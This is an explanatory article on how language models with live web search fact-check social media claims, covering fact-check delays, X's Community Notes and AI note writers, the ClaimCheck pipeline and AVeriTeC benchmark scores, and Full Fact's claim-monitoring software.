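# Real-time fact-checking of social media claims by language models with live search

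## Checking a claim while it is still spreading

A fact-check is a published judgement on whether a claim is true, with the evidence for it. Specialist organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain write many of them, and news agencies including Reuters, AP and AFP have their own fact-checking teams. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014.

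Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, now do some of this work. Social media users ask them whether a post is true, automated accounts use them to write correction notes, and fact-checking teams use them to spot new claims. A model that can search the web answers in seconds, faster than any newsroom. But a fast answer would be most useful in a claim's first hours, when the claim is hardest to judge because few people have looked into it.

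### Why fact-checks usually come late

A fact-checker has to trace where a claim came from, find documents and reach people who know the subject. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of stories on unreliable news websites, reports that this takes hours per story. Someone also has to decide whether the claim is worth that time. Fact-checking staff interviewed for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) said they look first at the popularity and reach of the person making the claim, then at the number of people it is likely to mislead. Both criteria favour claims that already have an audience or are sure to get one.

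The best measurement of the resulting delay comes from the 2022 US midterm elections. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that other researchers had logged on Twitter (now X) as they appeared. They found fact-checks for only 63 (47%). The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts about a rumour had already gone up by then. Popularity made less difference than the editors' criteria would suggest, as only 54% of the most viral rumours were checked. The type of claim mattered more, with fact-checkers covering all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about voters being kept from voting.

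Other data look better for fact-checkers. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) estimates that claims about COVID-19 in 2020 had received, on average, 35% of their eventual online attention when the first fact-check appeared. The figure was 16% for the idea that coffee cures the coronavirus and 71% for the claim that a Harvard professor had been arrested for creating the virus. Medical rumours can circulate for months, which may give fact-checkers more time than they have with election rumours. In both cases, a good part of the audience sees the claim before the correction, and corrections tend to work less well the later they arrive.

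### From paid fact-checkers to notes by users

For some years the large platforms paid professionals to check claims. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a programme with independent fact-checkers in 2016 and announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States (Lacourt, 2025, *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*). Meta replaced it there with a system modelled on X's Community Notes.

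Community Notes is a programme on X in which users write short notes on posts and other users rate them. X displays a note only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings both find it helpful. Such a note is labelled "Currently Rated Helpful" and appears publicly under the post, and is called a "shown note" here. Most notes are never shown. Among about 30,000 notes on health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours from the post to its first note and another 7.2 hours until the ratings produced a verdict, and 87.9% of the notes never collected enough ratings for any verdict. The crowd is therefore faster than the professionals were in 2022, but still slow.

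Users also correct different posts than professional fact-checkers do. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an article for the digital deception publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them. On X the figure was 20.5%. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old US programme. The low share on Instagram and Meta's claim can both be true if users mostly annotate posts that professionals would have passed over.

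In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it hoped they would end the need for its fact-checking programme there. During the test the notes are not public and the professional fact-checkers continue their work, as the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes often rely on professional fact-checks, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The same concern applies to any model that searches the web, since it too depends on somebody having done the reporting. Fewer people are now doing that work. Ryan counted ten new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped.

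On 1 July 2025, X announced that anyone could build an AI note writer, an automated account that submits Community Notes for human users to rate. The rule for deciding which notes are shown stayed the same, according to the announcement quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). By May 2026, eight of these accounts were writing half of all shown notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

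### What a model knows, and what live search adds

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Without live search, it has no record of an explosion that happened an hour ago. If a user asks about the explosion, the model can decline to answer or produce a plausible account based on older explosions. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor who studies corrections, says in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) that models have no "existing corpus of information about what's happening currently".

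Stale knowledge, meaning facts that were true when the model learned them but have since changed, is harder to notice. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes an AI note writer that placed an incident of 9 September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another automated note called the sitting president a private citizen. The first note had the correct date but still got the president wrong, most likely because the model combined new information with an outdated fact from training. Human raters kept both notes from public view.

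Live search, the usual remedy, lets a model query the web, or the platform itself, while it answers. The model writes a search query, software runs it and adds the text of the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its verdict with access to that text. Fetching documents and adding them to the input is called retrieval. The documents can also come from curated evidence, a collection chosen in advance for its quality, such as an archive of fact-checks. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between web search, which can cover emerging topics, and a prepared database, which is quick and gives control over the sources.

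An archive of fact-checks has no entry for a claim that nobody has checked, so a model checking a new claim has to search the open web. Early on, the web may contain nothing on the subject, a dozen pages that all repeat the rumour, or first reports that newsrooms will correct by the evening. Some sources are deliberately misleading. In DW's *Fact check* (2025), Tommaso Canetta of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica warned of Russian propaganda getting into the material that models draw on. A model with search therefore has to recognise when the evidence is too thin to support a verdict, which is harder than recognising whether it already knows the answer.

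### Requested checks and monitoring

One of the two ways to use such a model is a requested check, in which a user asks whether a claim is true. On X, users usually do this by replying to a post, tagging Grok, the platform's own chatbot, and asking "is this true?". The answer typically appears beneath the question within seconds, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collected 1.67 million such requests in English, made to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, from February to September 2025.

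Monitoring means continuously scanning posts for claims worth checking, without waiting for a question. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that Full Fact and other organisations run detection tools over news, politics and social media, and people then choose from the results. Monitoring also involves recognising reworded versions of old claims, because a rumour that has already been debunked can be answered at once. However, the earlier verdict may be out of date. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the example of a claim about infection rates, which may be wrong today and correct next week.

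Checking on request and monitoring miss different claims. People who believe a post have little reason to request a check, so the most persuasive falsehoods may draw the fewest requests. A request also can't come until the post has reached someone who doubts it. Monitoring could in principle catch a claim earlier, but software would then have to choose which claims to check, as editors do, from far more posts, and it can mistakenly correct a true post for people who had no doubts about it.

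Some systems, such as the AI note writers on X, fall between bots that answer users' questions and bots that search a whole platform for claims. AI note writers use a programming interface to fetch posts that X lists as eligible for community notes and to submit drafts, according to X's *Community Notes* developer pages. X also lets readers request a note on a post. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) reports that before X added this feature, no major platform gave users a direct way to request a fact-check.

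### Verdicts and scores

PolitiFact sorts claims into six categories: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". Snopes has a similar scale with extra labels such as "miscaptioned" and "scam". Community Notes contributors mark a post as either potentially misleading or not misleading, and X never displays notes of the second type. Researchers who test models usually borrow one of these scales and often add a label that lets the model abstain when the evidence does not yet allow a verdict. DeVerna and colleagues, for example, added "Not Enough Information" to PolitiFact's six labels.

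The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims that a model gets right, but it misleads when one verdict dominates, as it does in fact-checking. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee et al., 2023) reports that only about 11% of PolitiFact's articles from 2016 to 2022 ended in true or mostly true. Many studies therefore use macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. For the category "true", precision is the share of the model's "true" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true claims that the model labels "true". Each category's F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average over the categories.

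Suppose a test has 100 claims, 90 false and 10 true. Model A answers "false" every time. Model B correctly labels 80 of the false claims and eight of the true ones, and mislabels the rest. Model C gives the same answers as B, except that it abstains on the ten false claims that B called true. The scorer counts those abstentions as misses.

| Model | Right out of 100 | F1 for "false" | F1 for "true" | Macro F1 |
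|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B | 88 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| C | 88 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Model A has the best accuracy but is useless. C beats B because an abstention lowers the score less than a wrong verdict does. B's ten errors sharply lower the precision of its "true" label, while C's ten abstentions don't affect the precision of that label. One weakness of macro F1 is that it ignores how far a wrong verdict is from the correct one. If PolitiFact rated a claim "pants on fire", a model that answers "false" is marked as wrong as one that answers "true".

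### What counts as correct

Most tests count a verdict as correct if it matches a professional fact-checker's, so it matters how often the professionals agree with each other. Lee and colleagues found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers reviewed the other 228 by hand and found that 98 ratings differed because the organisations used different rating scales, 59 because they focused on different aspects of the claim, and 57 because the claims were not quite the same. Only one case was a direct contradiction, over whether "anyone" in a politician's sentence about voter fraud included citizens.

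This result is reassuring about broad verdicts but less so about exact labels, and it covers only claims that two organisations both chose to check. Ordinary posts are messier. According to Wack and Warren, three fact-checkers hired for the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand rated 188 such posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. A model that agrees with a fact-checker on 60% of these posts may be doing about as well as a second fact-checker.

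The remaining 13 disagreements matter most for fresh claims because they arose from timing. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack "Unproven". PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later. Snopes had not made a mistake, because the evidence was not yet available. But a test that uses the final verdict as its answer key would mark "Unproven" as wrong and give full marks to a model that guessed "False" on the first day without evidence.

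### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of study help show how well these systems work. Builders' reports describe how a tool operates and give the builders' own test scores. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of claims with known answers, allow a fair comparison between models, though mostly on old claims. Journalists test public chatbots on current news, usually with small samples. Platform records cover real use on a huge scale but don't include verified answers to score against. Field trials can compare AI-written notes with human-written ones under live conditions, and experiments on readers measure whether a correction changes anyone's mind. Most of the published tests used models older than those of late 2026, so each score applies only to the model tested, at the date of the test.

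## How a model checks one claim with live search

ClaimCheck, a system from the University of Texas at Arlington, takes a claim as text and returns a verdict with a report on how it was reached. Its code and prompts are public, so readers can follow a claim through every stage. Putta, Devasier and Li described a first version in *ClaimCheck* (2025) and a simpler, more accurate one in a second *ClaimCheck* paper later that year.

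### Looking for an earlier fact-check

The first version starts with the step that takes the least work, checking whether somebody has already fact-checked the claim. It searches Google for the claim, keeps only results from 17 outlets such as Snopes, AFP and Africa Check, and gives the articles one by one to a language model. If an article is relevant, the model summarises it and the summary goes straight to the verdict step. If no article is relevant, the system treats the claim as new.

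In the developers' test, 15.8% of claims matched an earlier article. Matching raised overall accuracy from 59.8% to 62.6%. ClaimCheck got only 75.9% of the matched claims right, even though it had a professional's article to work from. One reason is that a single article can cover several rumours, and the model sometimes used the verdict on the wrong one. The second version has no matching step and searches the open web for every claim.

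### Searching, reading and judging

The second version uses one language model throughout, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. It has 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is small enough to run on a gaming computer.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The claim | One or more search queries |
| Search | The queries | Web addresses and short extracts from Google |
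| Summarising | One page at a time, with the claim | Up to five sentences, or "NONE" if the page is irrelevant |
| Synthesis | All the summaries | A short analysis and, if something is missing, a new query |
| Evaluation | The whole record | One of four verdicts, with reasons |

Each step adds its output to a running record, which the later steps read. If the synthesis step produces a new query, the system searches and summarises again. Checking a claim takes 66 seconds on average on a data-centre chip and 79 on a gaming card. To save time, the public demo reads only the top three results for each query.

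The small model often exceeded the five-sentence limit by copying long passages from a page. This sometimes made the record too long for the model's input, especially after a second round of searching.

The four possible verdicts are Supported, Refuted, Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking and Not Enough Evidence. In the first version, the model chose Not Enough Evidence far too often until the developers trained it further on example verdicts. The second version relies instead on written rules, under which Not Enough Evidence is "a last-resort option only" and a claim without any credible source behind it is Refuted. However, the first paper had listed this behaviour as an error, giving the example of a claim about a scam with fake Santander bank cards, which the model refuted because it had found no evidence.

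### The AVeriTeC benchmark

Both versions were tuned to and tested on AVeriTeC, a benchmark built from 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023). For each claim, an annotator wrote the questions that would settle it and answered them from web pages. A second annotator, who had not seen the professional fact-check, then reached a verdict from those questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers dropped any claim still in dispute.

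Developers usually report results on a set of 500 claims, mostly from September and October 2020. In this set, 61.0% of the claims are Refuted, 24.4% Supported, 7.6% Conflicting and 7.0% Not Enough Evidence. A program that always answered "Refuted" would label 61% of the claims correctly.

Some of the labels are debatable. "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" is labeled Refuted, while "Joe Biden said he wants to ban fracking in the US", from four days earlier, is labeled Conflicting. Because of such cases, Putta and colleagues suspect that no system can score much above 80%.

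### What the 76.4% is worth

Putta and colleagues compared the second version with several earlier research systems and with models working alone. Some systems searched the web, and others searched pages that the benchmark supplies for each claim.

| System | Model | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B | None | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o | None | 53.2% |
| Always "Refuted" | None | None | 61.0% |
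| DEFAME | GPT-4o | Web | 70.5% |
| InFact | GPT-4o | Supplied pages | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o with OpenAI's search | GPT-4o | Web, no date limit | 74.6% |
| HerO | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Supplied pages | 75.2% |
| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-4B | Web | 76.4% |

ClaimCheck's lead over HerO is six claims out of 500, which could easily be chance. More interestingly, a small model with a good procedure performed about as well as models many times its size. Search and the step-by-step procedure added 24 points to Qwen3-4B's score from memory.

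The developers also ran ablations, tests that change one part of a system to see how much it matters. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers. Turning this off for every step lowered accuracy from 75% to 54% on a random sample of 100 claims. Turning it off only for evaluation gave 65%, and only for summarising gave 66%. Turning it off only for planning or only for synthesis lowered accuracy by three or four points, too little to mean much with 100 claims. A version of Qwen3 eight times larger scored 76%, about the same, and took twice as long. OpenAI's o4-mini reached only 67%, probably because the developers had written the prompts for Qwen3.

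None of these tests removed the rule that a claim without sources is Refuted, so how much the rule contributes to the 76.4% is unknown. The rule is likely to be right on AVeriTeC, where Refuted claims outnumber Not Enough Evidence claims by almost nine to one. It is a bad rule for a two-hour-old claim, because even a true claim may not have a credible source yet.

### Keeping later pages out of the test

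Every AVeriTeC claim comes from a published fact-check, and a search without a date limit can find that article. GPT-4o with OpenAI's search often found it. ClaimCheck searched only pages published before the date of the claim, so its result is more credible than GPT-4o's.

Such limits don't keep out all later information, however. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions, fetching about a hundred pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some sites had updated an old page, and others showed new headlines beside an old article. These rates don't carry over directly to ClaimCheck, which reads far fewer pages per claim and checks facts rather than making forecasts.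 But leakage was worst for the oldest cutoffs, 2021 and 2022, and the AVeriTeC test claims are older still.

The benchmark has similar gaps. When annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be days later. About 6% of the answers for the 500 test claims come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already covered the same claim.

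A perfect date limit would restrict the model to the web as it was before the claim appeared, with no first reports of a new event and no copies of the rumour. AVeriTeC therefore mostly tests whether older pages can settle a claim. That suits a claim about how a senator voted years ago, but not one about breaking news, such as an explosion this morning.

### A claim four hours old

Suppose that at 9 a.m. someone posts: "Four workers died in a chemical leak at Lindmouth harbour this morning." Lindmouth is a made-up town. Ammonia did leak in a cold store there, and two workers are in hospital, but nobody has died. The port authority will say so at 3 p.m., but a user asks a model to check the post at 1 p.m.

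**Matching.** No fact-checker has covered the leak yet. The search may still return a years-old article debunking a similar rumour about the same harbour. If the model mistakes the two claims for the same one, it will apply the old verdict to the new event.

**Planning.** The obvious query repeats the post's wording, so it mostly finds pages that repeat the post. A search for the port authority or the fire service would be more likely to find an informed source. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 AVeriTeC claims by hand, their early system's queries had found useful evidence for nine, while the annotators' questions would have found it for 16.

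*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) gives the real example of a claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary. DEFAME searched for roughly the words of the claim and concluded that the evidence conflicted. A version with instructions drawn from AFP's guidelines also searched for Trump's statements and for an executive order. It found that state and local governments are mainly responsible for public health, and correctly refuted the claim.

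When the model searches at 1 p.m., no page exists that would settle the claim. Google returns a 2019 article about an accident that killed four people at the same harbour, and a few sites that have copied the post.

Pages that are on the subject but don't answer the question are known to mislead models. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 65 claims for which the right answer was "not enough information". With a small collection of documents, which often held nothing on the subject, the model got 49 right. With all of Wikipedia to search, it got 14 right, and nearly all its errors were firm verdicts of true or false.

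**Summarising.** The 2019 article poses the greatest risk at this step. ClaimCheck's prompt asks for a page's date if one is available, but the site may also show today's date or headlines around the article. If the summary leaves out the year, the four deaths in 2019 can look as if they happened this morning. The later steps can't easily correct this because they work from the summaries, not the pages.

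**Synthesis.** Four sites have copied the post, so the record now contains four matching summaries that add no evidence beyond the post itself. ClaimCheck's prompt for this step has no instruction to check whether the sources are independent, although AFP's procedures require it. The model can only request another search, so it can't phone the port authority or wait until three.

**Evaluation.** The right verdict at 1 p.m. is Not Enough Evidence. If the copies are still in the record, the model will probably return Supported, which is wrong. If the summarising step has removed them, no credible source remains and the verdict under the rules is Refuted. That will match the port authority's 3 p.m. statement, but only by luck, because the same pages would have led to Refuted even if four people had died.

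This step can also go wrong when the evidence is perfect. In one test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the model concluded in its written reasoning that a claim about Labor Day was false, then entered the verdict "supported". When the researchers sent the same 293 requests again, 20 verdicts changed.

### How the errors compound

Suppose that each of the five steps in the table is right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that one error is enough to spoil the verdict. The chance that all five steps are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of verdicts would involve at least one error. For 95% of claims to pass through without an error, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

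In practice, the steps are not independent. A bad query makes every later step harder, but a second search can make up for a bad first one. A faulty chain can also reach the right verdict by accident, as with the harbour claim. The 77% is therefore an illustration, and it is close to ClaimCheck's 76.4% only by coincidence.

Measurements suggest that finding the evidence is the weakest step. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) report in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when systems received evidence chosen by human annotators instead of the evidence they had found themselves. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, a model tested by Pavlíček and colleagues scored 65% when it received the annotators' questions and answers, and 36% when it had to search an archive of web pages for each claim. Extra rounds of searching did not reliably make up the difference.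 They help even less with a new claim, because the missing page may not have been written yet.

The 65% score also shows that judging a claim is hard even with the evidence in hand. Part of the shortfall came from deliberate rules that replaced a firm verdict with "not enough information" whenever the model could not properly support it. Without those rules, the system would have scored 71%. Caution lowers scores on this benchmark, which helps to explain why ClaimCheck's prompt discourages it.

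### Stronger checkers of 2026

Newer systems leave more of the procedure to the model. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose at every turn whether to search, open a page, or stop and give a verdict. They first trained it on worked examples that a stronger model had corrected step by step. They then trained it on claims it still got wrong, rewarding correct verdicts and adding a small bonus for avoiding unnecessary searches.

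OpenFC scored 75.4% on AVeriTeC, slightly below ClaimCheck's published figure but under stricter conditions. The researchers excluded every page newer than the claim or without a clear date, and they blocked fact-checking sites. When they ran ClaimCheck themselves with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, it scored 47.4%. The change of model is one possible reason, given what had happened with o4-mini. A published score may not hold when the model and test conditions change. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own search scored highest in the comparison, at 77.0%, but it did not use the researchers' filtered search tool, so pages newer than the claim may have helped it.

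Chen and colleagues, by contrast, built their system, SkillCheck, without training a model. It is the version of DEFAME with AFP's guidelines. The researchers turned the guidelines into short instruction files, including one on whether sources are independent, and the model loads the ones it needs. SkillCheck scored 76.9% on AVeriTeC with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, searching the supplied pages. On 199 newer claims, its best score was 62.9%, with a different model searching the open web under a date limit. The claims and the model also differ, so the open web accounts for only some of the gap.

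AFP's instructions also made the system more careful, which sometimes led to answers that the benchmark counted as errors. One AVeriTeC claim puts the urban share of Nigeria's population at 52%. DEFAME found estimates of 53 to 54% and accepted the claim, which matched the benchmark. SkillCheck required a figure for the right year, found none and abstained, which counted as an error.

The accuracy figures don't show how rarely these systems abstain correctly. SkillCheck has an accuracy of 76.9% but a macro F1 of only 0.48, and OpenFC has an accuracy of 75.4% but a macro F1 of 0.52. In the second AVeriTeC competition, according to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system scored above 0.1 on Not Enough Evidence or on Conflicting Evidence.

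## How tools watch social media for claims to check

Monitoring tools look for claims in a stream of posts, broadcasts and videos, whereas the systems described so far start with a claim that somebody has typed in. The tools collect this material, pick out sentences that can be checked, group repeats of the same claim, match claims to existing fact-checks and rank the rest by reach and likely harm. They then pass the highest-ranked claims to a person or another model.

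Full Fact AI, software from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, performs most of these steps. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use it every day, according to the charity's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025).

### From a third of a million sentences to ten fact-checks

Full Fact's software takes in newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media pages and Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. Each organisation that uses the software chooses its own sources. The software turns speech into text and splits everything into single sentences. During scheduled events such as election debates it transcribes live, so an alert about a repeated claim can reach a fact-checker while the politician is still speaking.

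Most sentences contain nothing to check. Full Fact filters them out with BERT, an early Google language model that classifies text rather than writing it. Staff trained it on tens of thousands of hand-labelled examples, according to a newsletter of the International Fact-Checking Network. It separates claims about quantities or cause and effect from other statements, such as predictions, which nobody can verify yet. Another model sorts articles into 17 topics, such as health and education.

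In *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (2025), Peter Cunliffe-Jones of the University of Westminster and Andrew Dudfield, who leads Full Fact's AI work, describe how few claims are left at the end. The rough daily numbers are:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Sentences collected | About 330,000 |
| Sentences of a type worth keeping | Tens of thousands |
| Claims that people consider | Several dozen |
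| Full fact-checks written | At most 10 |

### Matching new sentences to old fact-checks

False claims often reappear in different words. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* analyses 112 Full Fact articles about content that AI made or may have made. In 47 of them, the evidence included the content's resemblance to something fact-checkers had already debunked.

Tools have a large pool of published fact-checks to match against. Fact-checkers add a standard set of tags called ClaimReview to their articles so that search engines and other software can find them. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses 236,954 such records. The records dated between January 2019 and April 2024 come from 236 organisations and cover 51 languages.

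To compare a sentence with an earlier claim, Full Fact's software turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should have similar vectors. But this method often confused different people or places, since "four workers died at Lindmouth harbour" is close in meaning to the same sentence about another harbour. Full Fact therefore added a component that checks whether both sentences mention the same people, organisations and numbers, and trained another model to estimate how likely the sentences are to match. More recently it began using a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages.

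When a new sentence matches an old fact-check, the tool alerts the user. Full Fact has used these alerts to contact several MPs who kept repeating the same misleading claim about migrant numbers. The same matching can also group similar new posts, which shows how many versions of a claim are circulating.

Real matches are rare, however. Of the 100,000 sentences the software compared each day in 2021, between zero and ten were real matches, according to Full Fact's *Bad information ruins lives* (2021).

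### Why most flags would be wrong

Any detector has trouble when false posts are rare. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are false, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the true and the false ones, it flags 9,500 of the 10,000 false posts but also 49,500 of the 990,000 true ones. Only about 16% of its 59,000 flags are right. Even a low error rate on true posts produces most of the flags, because true posts outnumber false ones 99 to one.

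For the same reason, accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to performance on a live stream. On the AVeriTeC test set, where 61% of claims are Refuted, 97% of the same detector's flags would be right if all the other claims counted as true. On Full Fact's 100,000 sentences a day in 2021, it would have raised about 5,000 false alerts alongside at most ten real matches.

A better detector helps, and so does a stricter one that flags only the clearest cases. The third row below is an invented example of a strict detector.

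| Detector | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of both kinds | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Right on 99% of both kinds | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Flags 20% of false posts and 0.05% of true ones | 2,000 | 495 | 80% |

The strict detector misses 8,000 false posts. That may be acceptable to an organisation that can write only ten fact-checks a day and so would never have checked most of them. But it also means that the absence of a flag is no evidence that a post is true.

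Ranking is similar but has no fixed cut-off. The software scores each claim, and people work down from the highest score until they run out of time. A wrong entry on a morning list takes a fact-checker about a minute to dismiss. If the software published its flags as verdicts, 49,500 true posts in the example would be wrongly labelled. At a minute per flag, people would need 983 hours to review them all first.

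Another option is to pass the flagged posts to a slower, more careful model with live search. If that model were also right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent of the detector's, it would confirm the flags on 9,025 false posts and 2,475 true ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. Independence is doubtful for new claims, because a true but surprising report can look suspicious to the detector and have no pages yet to support it, so both models could get it wrong.

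Full Fact asks models questions that the text itself can answer, such as who is claiming what, or whether two claims mean essentially the same thing. It never asks them whether a claim is true because, it said in February 2025, no model could judge that reliably. Models have improved since then, but as the table shows, even a detector that is right 99% of the time would be wrong in half of its flags. Martel, the marketing professor, suggests in Glauser's article that AI systems could refer breaking news and claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers.

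### Deciding what is worth checking

Full Fact's software scores each claim for "checkworthiness", the likelihood that it deserves a fact-checker's time. The software has done this in two stages since May 2025, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. It first uses keyword lists to find sentences on chosen topics, such as asylum seekers or energy policy. A generative model then scores each claim on whether it affects many people or just one, and whether it is specific and measurable. Personal experiences and predictions score low because nobody can check them. Journalists get the ranked lists every morning.

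In one case, the list included a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and got a newspaper to correct its coverage. In another, the software found the section on vaccines in a two-hour podcast, so staff didn't have to listen to all of it. Full Fact's descriptions of the tool include such examples but no figure for how many important claims the ranking misses.

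Such a figure would be hard to produce because there is no good record of which claims deserve checking. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* notes that past choices are a poor guide, since fact-checkers lack the resources to check every claim that deserves it. Popularity can also mislead, because breaking news is often both popular and accurate.

Harm is just as hard to score. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Full Fact staff assessed the 112 items by asking whether people would come away with a substantially false idea, whether enough people believed it, and whether the believers could and would act on it. They found little or no potential for harm in 66 items. Too few people had believed the claim in 24 of these, the topic was trivial in 19, the claim was only slightly inaccurate in 17, and the believers lacked the means or motive to act in the other six.

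People had already selected these items, and some low-harm choices were probably deliberate, because Full Fact also picks claims that are useful for teaching people about misinformation. Still, evidence about who believes a claim builds up only as the claim spreads, so in the first hours a ranking has to rely on the topic, the wording and whatever is known about the audience.

### Prebunking at Scale

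Many claims now appear in short videos, either spoken or shown as captions. Full Fact and the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es are working with the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) to build a tool that monitors these videos.

Maldita.es' *Prebunking at Scale* (2025) describes software that monitors YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram Reels and extracts claims from speech and on-screen text. It then groups the claims into narratives, meaning storylines that recur across platforms and languages. Users can search by date, topic, language or virality and receive an alert when a harmful narrative is growing fast in their region. Fact-checkers review the output and decide what to publish.

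The first version of Prebunking at Scale covered five languages, and its builders planned to add more than 15 others in 2026. Hive Mind's *Monitoring digital threats to information integrity with AI supported tools* reports that the project's models process thousands of claims and sort them into health, conflict, the European Union, migration and climate. According to *Prebunking at scale*, a page by the Croatian partner Faktograf, 46 member organisations take part and Google.org pays for the project.

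EFCSN's *Prebunking at Scale* describes the monitoring tool as still under development and open only to fact-checkers that the network has certified. The public gets the prebunking material, some of it through a monthly newsletter, but not the alerts. Faktograf promises on its page that the tool "will predict" the language and topic of coming misinformation. Testing that would require logging every alert and counting how many of the narratives later spread, and neither Maldita.es nor EFCSN reports such a count. False alarms also matter, because a warning about a narrative that would have died out could introduce people to it.

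### Requests to Grok as a warning sign

X users' requests to Grok are another signal of which posts to check. The Grok-is-this-True Tracker, a public dashboard by Indicator, shows which posts attracted the most requests in English. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, strongly advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news, but argues that many "is this true?" replies are a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers. Because users have already done some filtering, the base rate of false posts among those they ask about is probably much higher than in the whole stream.

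For each day, the tracker picks the post that drew the most distinct fact-checking replies from Grok within 24 hours of being posted. It shows the number of requests, the middle reply in order of time, and any Community Notes that users have attached or proposed. Simple software sorts Grok's replies into true, false and mixed, mostly by their opening sentence. These labels only summarise what Grok wrote, so readers have to judge the post themselves.

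A daily list with a 24-hour window is more useful for studying what spread yesterday than for catching a claim in its first hour. The data on notes can arrive several days later. Someone with live access to the replies could instead watch for a sudden rise in requests. X uses a similar signal when it sends posts to AI note writers after users flag them.

### What the CheckThat! competition measures

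CheckThat! is an annual competition for research systems at CLEF, a European conference. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the fact-checking process as choosing claims, finding earlier fact-checks, gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and writing an article. The 2026 tasks were finding the study behind a post, judging claims that contain numbers, and writing the article. None tested the choice of claims, although experts have repeatedly told the organisers that this step is very important to them.

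The first task resembles claim matching. A post mentions a study without linking to it, as in "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", and the system has to find the right paper among 10,000. It scores 1 if the right paper is first on its list, 1/2 if it is second and so on to 1/5, and 0 if the paper is not in the top five. CheckThat!'s *Task 1* page lists an average score of 0.763 for the best of 37 teams, with 0.782 for English posts and 0.715 for German ones.

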